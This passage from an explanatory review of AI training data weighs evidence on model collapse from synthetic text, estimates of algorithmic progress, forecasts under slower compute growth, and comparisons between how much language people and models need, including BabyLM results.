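That set-up throws away the human text after the first generation. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared this with keeping all earlier data and adding each new batch to it. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the nth batch is 1/n of the pool and adds error in proportion to 1/n². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, so the error stays bounded even as the human share of the pool shrinks towards zero. If the human text is discarded, the error still grows with the logarithm of n even when each batch is larger than the last.

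Synthetic text can do harm even when the error it causes is bounded. The survey in *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof of "strong" collapse, in which a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop further data from improving a model. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) found that a model stays close to the original distribution only if the amount of synthetic text is exponentially smaller than the amount of real text. *Position* (2025) argues, in reply to the more pessimistic readings, that a fixed share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to avoid collapse. Part of this dispute is over whether "collapse" means an error that grows without limit or one that stops falling. The second is the more relevant danger for someone trying to stretch a limited supply of text.

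Later theoretical work covers the case where developers keep collecting human text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) derives a threshold weight for newly collected real data, above which collapse does not occur. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome.

Most of these proofs describe models that generate text freely and train on all of it. Rephrasing bases each new document on a human one, and developers can test generated code or mathematics before training on it, so the proofs probably overstate the danger for developers who take such care. The experiments of Roberts and colleagues fit this view, since training on a mixture of web text and rewrites worked better than training on either alone. However, those experiments cover only one generation of rewriting.

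Developers have less control over machine-written pages that other people put on the web. To limit such material, Roberts and colleagues dropped every page dated 2023 or later from their natural text. A developer who did the same for a full-scale run would also lose the human-written pages from those years.

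## Has past progress come from compute, data or better methods?

Data filters, synthetic text and new network designs can all improve a model without more training compute. Researchers usually group these changes as algorithmic progress. They measure it by how much less compute developers need each year to get the same result.

### Measuring progress as compute saved

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains gains in compute efficiency with a curve of capability against training compute. A better method shifts the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the gain. If a result that used to take 10²⁴ FLOPs now takes 2 × 10²³, the gain is fivefold. Epoch AI gives data filtering as an example of such a method, so "algorithmic" progress by this definition includes better data.

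Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually estimate how much improvement the extra compute should have produced and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this estimate to the Solow residual, which economists use to measure productivity. Any error in the estimated effect of compute also produces an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

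The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They added time to the Chinchilla law. In simplified form,

L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β,

where t is the number of years since a base date, and g and h are the rates at which parameters and tokens become more effective. After t years, a developer can reach the same loss with N smaller by a factor of e^(gt) and D smaller by a factor of e^(ht). Compute is 6ND, so it falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year.

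Fitted to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, the method gives a fall in the compute needed of about threefold a year, or a halving every eight months. The total gain is roughly 22,000-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, notes that training compute grew by seven orders of magnitude over the same period. On a logarithmic scale, then, compute accounts for about 62% of the combined growth and algorithms for 38%. The split is uncertain because later models tended to have both more compute and better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2025 critique by Parker Whitfill, who argues that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress about tenfold.

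### From 6 to 60 times a year

Ho and colleagues made a newer estimate in 2025 with their capability scale, which joins many benchmarks, so it includes gains from post-training. They assumed that

capability = k × ln F + b,

where F is training compute, k is the effect of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb, the same capability takes e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

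To measure k, Ho and colleagues needed models that shared a training recipe but differed in compute. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, and the average k was 0.168. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies a gain of about 6 times a year (e^(0.297/0.168)). But the result depends heavily on the family used. The gain is 5 times a year with Llama, 4 with Llama 2 and 20 with Llama 3.1. They are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it, and their full range runs from 1 to 50.

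The best models on this scale improved by 0.55 units a year. With compute held fixed, they would have improved by about 0.3, so algorithms account for a little over half of the progress. The estimate of 0.3 has a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of perhaps 60% or 80%.

A still higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. It covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, the author identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The weighted average across levels is a 57-fold fall in compute per year, and the median is 16-fold.

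These figures describe catching up to a known level, which can be faster than progress at the frontier. Once a strong model exists, other developers know the result is possible and can train smaller models on its output.

The fitted lines give rates ranging from a factor of 2 a year at one level to 30,000 at another, and each line is based on eight models or fewer. In a comment on the full post on the forum LessWrong, one critic argued that two models drove the result, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, because their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When the author repeated the analysis without them, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic conceded the error.

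Other objections still stand. Later models may be better tuned to benchmarks, and reasoning models use extra compute when they run, which isn't counted in training compute. The author forecast 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The analysis is decent evidence that catching up is faster than threefold a year, but weak evidence for any particular rate.

### Gains that grow with scale

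The 3-fold and 6-fold estimates come from formulas in which a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption on small models with up to 29 million parameters. They changed one component of a Transformer at a time, including the optimiser, the normalisation and the way the network encodes word order. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together with the earlier switch from LSTMs to Transformers, all the changes reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

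The advantage of Transformers over LSTMs grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one target loss to 29-fold at a lower one. The researchers extrapolated it to 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers sized by the Kaplan law | 352× | 72% |
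| Kaplan's split of parameters and tokens to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| All of these | about 3,360× | 100% |

Two changes produced 88% of the gain. The total gain is equivalent to a factor of 2.1 a year, compared with nearly 3 in the 2024 estimate. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the same improvements might produce only about a 20-fold gain.

If a method's advantage grows with compute, and compute grows about fourfold a year, efficiency will seem to improve every year even if nobody invents anything. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. It doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because the models' advantage over them stays twofold.

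The evidence that progress came from a few large changes is suggestive but not conclusive. The total is a long extrapolation and is very sensitive to the fitted exponents. The experiments also leave out many recent methods. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists more than half a dozen that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have used in their published models, including networks with hundreds of experts and training to predict several tokens at once.

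*Algorithmic progress in language models* had also allowed the scaling exponents to change, and found that these changes made a negligible contribution. But its formula let the exponents change slightly each year, so it may fit a single abrupt change of architecture poorly. The two studies also measured different things, because Gundlach and colleagues fitted an exponent for compute. Neither study shows that newer methods have raised the data exponent.

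Scale dependence matters less when a developer compares recent methods at nearly the same scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. If so, compute would grow too little between measurements to inflate the result much. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

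### Crossing old and new datasets with old and new models

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) directly tested datasets, which Gundlach and colleagues did not do. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose a published model recipe and a public dataset that represented the state of open research. They then trained models with combinations of these recipes and datasets at several compute budgets, up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

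The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and differ in optimiser, normalisation, activation functions and starting values. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, draws on crawls of the whole web, and its developers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model.

Patel and Han compared benchmark scores instead of losses because the training text varied. They used OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained models from several random starting points to reduce the noise in these scores.

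At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data gave the same improvement as using 12.0 times as much compute, and better model recipes gave the same improvement as using 3.7 times as much. The two gains were mostly independent, so a newer recipe helped even with an older dataset. The sum of the dataset and recipe effects explained 88% of the variation in scores.

If the gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Better data contributes 1.5-fold a year and better recipes 1.2-fold. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the total.

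Patel and Han warn against reading this as proof that work on models mattered little. Much of that work made larger training runs possible, for example by keeping training stable or reducing the memory a network needs. A test at one small compute budget doesn't measure that benefit.

They also expect data quality to matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from good text mixed with bad. A strict filter would leave so little text that a large model would have to repeat it dozens of times, and developers who overtrain their models need even more text. Experiments by Mohri and colleagues are consistent with this view, since raw text eventually beat filtered text in their larger models. The choice of benchmarks may also favour newer datasets, because filters that select educational pages tend to keep text that resembles exam questions.

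The result is still the best direct comparison of public datasets with public model recipes. It is weaker evidence about the leading laboratories, whose datasets are private and whose training runs use millions of times as much compute. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text. They argue that if synthetic text cannot usefully enlarge a dataset, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because filtering cannot keep improving a fixed body of text, but they say they have no particular reason to expect such a stall.

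### What Anthropic has disclosed

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities over the past few years. According to 机器之心, he considers pretraining loss a far better guide to capability than total training compute. He also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOPs. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

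Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ FLOPs, and many used far fewer. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic has since said the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply there that the largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

Kaplan has seen data that outsiders have not, which makes the statement more credible. But Anthropic has not published a breakdown of the gains, and "algorithmic progress" may well include better data. The statement also supports Anthropic's position on regulation. California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOPs as a legal threshold for frontier models, and Anthropic has argued since June for lowering it to 10²⁵.

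Other developers have kept increasing the size of their training runs. Our World in Data reports Epoch AI's estimate that training GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, the highest figure in the database. About half of the notable models listed there, including many of the newest, have no compute estimate.

### Saving compute without saving text

A gain in compute efficiency can increase the amount of text a developer needs. Suppose a new network design halves the operations per parameter and changes nothing else, so that C = 3ND instead of 6ND. A model of the same size trained on the same text then reaches the same loss with half the compute. But a developer who keeps the old compute budget can train a larger model on more tokens, and by the Chinchilla rule should use about 1.4 times as much text.

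If a method makes each token worth two, the model needs half as many tokens and therefore half the compute. In the 2024 formula, h measures this kind of progress and g measures progress in the use of parameters. The published rate of threefold a year combines the two.

If developers always train on 20 tokens per parameter, savings in compute can be roughly converted into savings in data. The number of tokens is then proportional to the square root of compute, so a threefold saving in compute at the same loss cuts the tokens needed by a factor of 1.7, and a sixfold saving cuts them by a factor of 2.4. That would be progress in data efficiency, but frontier developers use their savings to train better models. If their compute grows fivefold a year, they need 2.2 times as much text each year at the same ratio, however good their methods become.

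| Estimate | Yearly gain in compute efficiency | What it implies about text |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | Includes some data efficiency, combined with better use of parameters |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | Little, since it also includes post-training |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Very little, since later models can learn from the output of stronger ones |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | Mixed, since the move to Chinchilla's split required more text |
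| Patel and Han, data only | 1.5× | More learning per token processed, from a much larger pool |

Patel and Han's result is most relevant to data, but it does not measure how much unique text a model needs. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs processes about 5.8 billion tokens, which is less than OpenWebText holds, so their runs had little need to repeat even the smallest dataset. The newer datasets were better because their developers had far more text to choose from. If the 2.1% of a raw web crawl that passed the strictest filter of Mohri and colleagues were 12 times as useful per token as unfiltered text, one pass over it would be only a quarter as useful as one pass over the whole crawl. Such filtering greatly helps a developer who is short of compute, but not one who has already collected all the available text.

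None of these historical rates measures data efficiency in the sense of Kim and colleagues, who held the unique text fixed and asked how low the loss could go. Developers have found ways to use much less compute, but their record gives little indication of how fast they could learn to use less text if they tried, because for most of the period they had no need to.

### Forecasts when compute growth slows

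Forecasters often multiply the growth of compute by the rate of algorithmic progress to get the growth of "effective compute". With compute growing 4.5-fold and algorithms improving threefold each year, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year. This calculation treats the two as independent, although researchers need compute to test new algorithms.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, drop that assumption. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI agent completes half the time. It had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their model has three steps:

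- The time horizon is a function of A × C, where C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms.
- A improves as researchers use experimental compute, E. In the long run, the growth rate of A is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of E.
- Training and experimental compute grow at the same rate.

The time horizon and compute had both grown at steady rates, so their growth rates are proportional. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year, the doubling time of the horizon rises from 7 months to 14. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year despite the slower growth in compute, the doubling time would rise only to about 10 months.

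Whitfill and colleagues checked one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. As the model predicts, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, at a similar rate in both families. The data also implied algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year, close to the 2024 estimate. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider this evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the largest models fell somewhat below the line.

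In OpenAI's own spending projections, compute growth slows after about 2028. With that slowdown, the model predicts that agents able to complete a one-month task half the time will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the predicted delay is seven years.

The forecast depends on the assumption that compute, not labour, limits research. AI systems that do much of the research themselves could weaken the link between compute and progress. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Doubling research compute alone then speeds up progress by 37%, and doubling labour alone speeds it up by 46%. METR had attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI, but Tadepalli calculates that the share falls below half once the likely growth in research compute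 is included.

Whitfill and colleagues' model has no separate term for text. It extrapolates from years when developers could enlarge their datasets along with their compute. If new text ran short, the same growth in pretraining compute would add less to the time horizon than it did in those years, and the forecast would be too optimistic unless researchers found ways to get more out of the text they had.

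## How much less data do people need, and does the comparison hold?

People learn language from far fewer words than models do, which is the main reason to think that much greater data efficiency is possible. The size of the gap depends on how one counts, and one has to stretch the count somewhat to reach the often-quoted factor of a million.

### Dividing the two numbers

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 15 waking hours a day, that makes roughly 200 million words by age 18. The psychologist Michael Frank told Stanford Engineering that a 16-month-old has probably heard 15 million words, which would also reach about 200 million by 18 at the same rate. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put the figure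 at about 50 million by age five, which would reach 180 million by 18. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* treats 105 million words by age four as a wild overestimate and suggests that the true number is at least 10 to 100 times smaller.

| Words a person meets by adulthood | Ratio to 10 trillion training tokens | Ratio to 33 trillion | Ratio to 200 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 330,000 | 1.1 million | 6.7 million |
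| 200 million | 50,000 | 165,000 | 1 million |

The middle column uses the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 datasets. For the ratio to reach a million, a model would need 200 trillion tokens against a person's 200 million words, which is more than any developer has published. Patel's "close to a million fold" relies on the upper part of his own range, tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Vegesna and colleagues, at Q Labs, also write 1,000,000, but their figures, 30 trillion and 200 million, give a ratio of 150,000. The table counts each word as one token. At 1.4 tokens per word, its ratio of 165,000 falls to about 120,000, so a factor of roughly 100,000 is easier to defend than a million.

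Even that number doesn't measure how many times more data-efficient people are, because a person and a frontier model end up with very different abilities. Several objections to the comparison are based on this difference.

### Patel's argument

Patel treats sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence and sees little recent progress on it. He thinks models have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He counts reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, because a checker picks out the successes from hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. This works only if the model already succeeds occasionally, so developers also pay experts to demonstrate skills. Patel points to job listings for people who turn old documents into polished Word files, and estimates that each skill requires at least hundreds of experts.

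He also infers that data drives most of the progress from how quickly rivals catch up. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, and a competitor can copy data by querying a model but can't copy its hidden training tricks. The inference is loose because methods spread too, including through papers that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish.

Patel thinks the inefficiency mostly doesn't matter for common office work. Someone who had to read every public repository on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer wouldn't be worth training, because they could then work on only one project at a time, whereas a trained model can be used in billions of sessions. Divided among a billion users, 33 trillion tokens come to 33,000 each, about as much language as a person encounters in 12 hours.

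This answers the objection about cost, but not the one about scarcity. Copying a model to every user doesn't produce more text on a subject that few people have written about. Patel makes an exception for jobs where people keep meeting problems unlike those in the training data. He counts software engineering among these jobs and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote. He says the laboratories plan to handle such work by automating AI research first and letting the automated researchers solve sample efficiency, though he leaves open whether they can.

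### Evolution as prior learning

Patel doubts that babies only look efficient because evolution did their pretraining. He argues that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes at two bits each (he says 3 gigabytes), and only 1% to 2% of it codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. He thinks evolution more probably found good settings and loss functions, and that the equivalent of training happens within a lifetime.

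The size of the genome limits what evolution could store, but a short set of instructions can still give a learner a large head start. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Beinborn, 2026) tested artificial head starts by training models first on music, artificial grammars or cellular automata (grids of cells that change by simple rules). These models reached a lower loss on language than models that started from random values. However, the lower loss didn't consistently improve their scores on linguistic tests, and additional language data was a more efficient way to get the benefit. Evolution may well explain much of the human advantage, but if it did so by producing a better learner, current methods lack that learner's design.

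### Sight, sound and active learning

Patel estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood would come to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Counting 10 to 100 billion tokens per person would shrink the gap with DeepSeek's dataset to a factor of 330 to 3,300. He argues that this extra data can't be what makes people intelligent, because blind and deaf people are as intelligent as anyone else. The example of blind people is strong evidence against a special role for vision. His further claim, that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million words, is weaker because he gives no count and a deaf child in a signing family is surrounded by language too.

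In 2024, Scientific American reported on a model that learned words from 61 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head, paired with transcribed speech. But pictures have not yet reduced the amount of text that models need. In BabyLM, an annual contest in training models on small amounts of text, no 2024 entry that used images beat the organisers' own image-and-text models. The only such entry in 2025 also fell short, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). The organisers suspect that the image data they supplied was partly to blame.

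Children also choose what to look at, ask about and try. Gert Westermann, quoted in Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, attributes the apparent ease with which they learn language to this active role in a rich social and physical world. BabyLM tried a crude version of this in 2025 by having a larger model correct or score what a small one wrote. This worked less well than ordinary pretraining, but a larger model's feedback is a poor substitute for a parent's.

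*The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) recorded 17 infants at home for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев* (Кузнецова–Фантони, 2026) reports that a group led by Uri Hasson at Princeton then trained a separate model, with no prior knowledge of language, on the speech around each of eight children. One part of the model cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict the next piece. The models went through the recordings day by day and replayed each day's speech at the end of that day, in imitation of sleep. From audio alone, they built vocabularies of several thousand words at almost the same pace as real children. Models trained on only part of the recordings learned far fewer words, and models without the nightly replay did poorly even with plenty of speech to learn from.

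That result shows that active choice isn't necessary for learning words, but it doesn't show the same for grammar or reasoning. If people replay what they hear, the brain processes more words than the 200 million they hear, so the fair comparison is between that figure and the number of unique tokens in a model's training data.

### Breadth of knowledge and learning from a prompt

A frontier model covers more languages, programming libraries and case law than any person knows, and much of its training text went into knowledge that nobody expects of an 18-year-old. Restricting the subject matter narrows the gap but doesn't clearly close it. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) set out to build a model limited to what American schools teach up to fifth grade. They filtered web text down to 88 billion tokens, which is still several hundred times the language a child of that age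 has encountered. They weren't looking for the smallest sufficient corpus, so the true gap for school knowledge could be smaller.

Once trained, a model can also pick up a new notation from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its parameters. On this view, pretraining is slow but the finished model learns about as fast as a person. But this ability takes a lot of text to acquire. Charpentier and colleagues found that it did not emerge robustly in models trained on BabyLM's data, and they cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood.

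The *LittleLearner* experiments also suggest a limit on what a prompt can add. Examples in the prompt strengthened skills that the school curriculum had taught, but gave no meaningful improvement on harder material outside it. Larger models and reinforcement learning didn't meaningfully improve results on that material either. The largest model had only 5 billion parameters, so frontier models may be more flexible. Patel's evidence about frontier models is less controlled but suggests a similar limit. Developers still buy huge numbers of demonstrations for models that have finished pretraining, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

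### Counting synapses

Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain is very large. Vegesna and colleagues count each of its roughly 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, as one parameter. By that count, a person with 200 million tokens has one token for every 500,000 parameters. The Chinchilla rule is 20 tokens for each parameter, which is 10 million times as many. They conclude that a dataset of 30 trillion tokens should be used to train networks with quintillions of parameters. Their scaling law for repeated text and ensembles also favors larger networks.

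Most of that factor of 10 million is the original data gap counted again. The Chinchilla rule matches 30 trillion tokens with 1.5 trillion parameters, so the brain has only 67 times as many parameters. The remaining factor of 150,000 is the ratio of the model's tokens to a person's. A network trained on 30 trillion tokens at the brain's ratio of one token per 500,000 parameters would have 15 quintillion parameters. By the 6ND rule, a single pass over those tokens would take about 2.7 × 10³³ FLOPs, some 5 million times the training compute of Grok 4.

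A synapse is also a doubtful equivalent for a parameter, because its effect depends on timing and recent activity, which a single number may describe badly. Many synapses serve sight, movement and control of the body, so it is inconsistent to count all of them but only the words a person encounters. Including Patel's 10 to 100 billion sensory tokens reduces the factor of 10 million to between 20,000 and 200,000.

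Patel doubts that model size could explain the gap. Under the Chinchilla formula, even unlimited parameters would cut the text needed for a given loss by only about a factor of ten, so he infers that people are on a different scaling curve. The formula covers only a single pass over the text, so the effect could be larger with repeated passes, but nobody has measured a larger one. The best multiplier from Slowrun's ensembles is 12.9. Multiplying it by Patel's ten gives only about 130, even though this counts some of the benefit twice.

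### The BabyLM challenge

The most direct way to compare people and models is to train a model on about as many words as a person encounters. The BabyLM competition has done this since 2023. Its main English tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words, and a newer multilingual track covers English, Dutch and Chinese. Since 2025, models may be trained for at most ten passes over their text. The organisers added the limit partly because dozens of repeats seemed unrealistic for a child and partly because extra passes favoured teams with more compute. The 2026 rules include images and feedback from a teacher model in the main tracks.

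The usual grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. The table combines results from Bazin and colleagues with scores from Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

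| Learner | Training words | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2026 baseline | 10 million | 65% |
| Ten leading 2026 entries, September | 10 million | 67% to 73% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| Best 2026 English entry, May | 100 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |
| Adults, combined judgement | | 96% |

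GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. In 2025, a diffusion model won on language tasks in the larger track, and a model that hides the words it predicts least well won in the smaller one. Arranging the text from easy to hard, the most popular idea, has not helped consistently. Progress has been slow by some measures. The diffusion model averaged 58.4 on language tasks, while the organisers' retrained GPT-BERT reached 63.0.

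Grammar scores were probably lower in 2026 more because of the rules than because of worse methods. The 2024 contest did not limit passes over the training data, and GPT-BERT itself scored only 72% as a 2026 baseline with 10 million words. The leading entry in September 2026 came from Qiushi Engine, an autonomous AI research system at Zhejiang University. It rewrote text more compactly and hid nearby clues so that the model had to use more distant ones. It averaged 42.25 over nine measures, 0.45 points more than the best entry from another team. The ten leading entries scored 36 to 41 on everyday physical reasoning, where guessing gives 37.5.

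The gap looks small on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, where some models trained on 100 million words score about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Training on trillions more tokens therefore improves basic grammar very little. The gap is clearer on harder constructions. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2 scored 65% on a test of grammar that children rarely hear, and did hardly better than chance at forming questions, whether it trained on 10 million or 50 million words. Children reach adult-like grammar by about age five, after some 50 million words. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, but it favours the models, which only have to rate one of two sentences as likelier, whereas people can judge a sentence on its own.

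### What the human case proves

People can learn a language, and then a profession, from a few hundred million words together with what they see, hear and do, so learning itself can't require trillions of tokens. This doesn't show that any known training method can do the same, or that such a method would run efficiently on computer chips.
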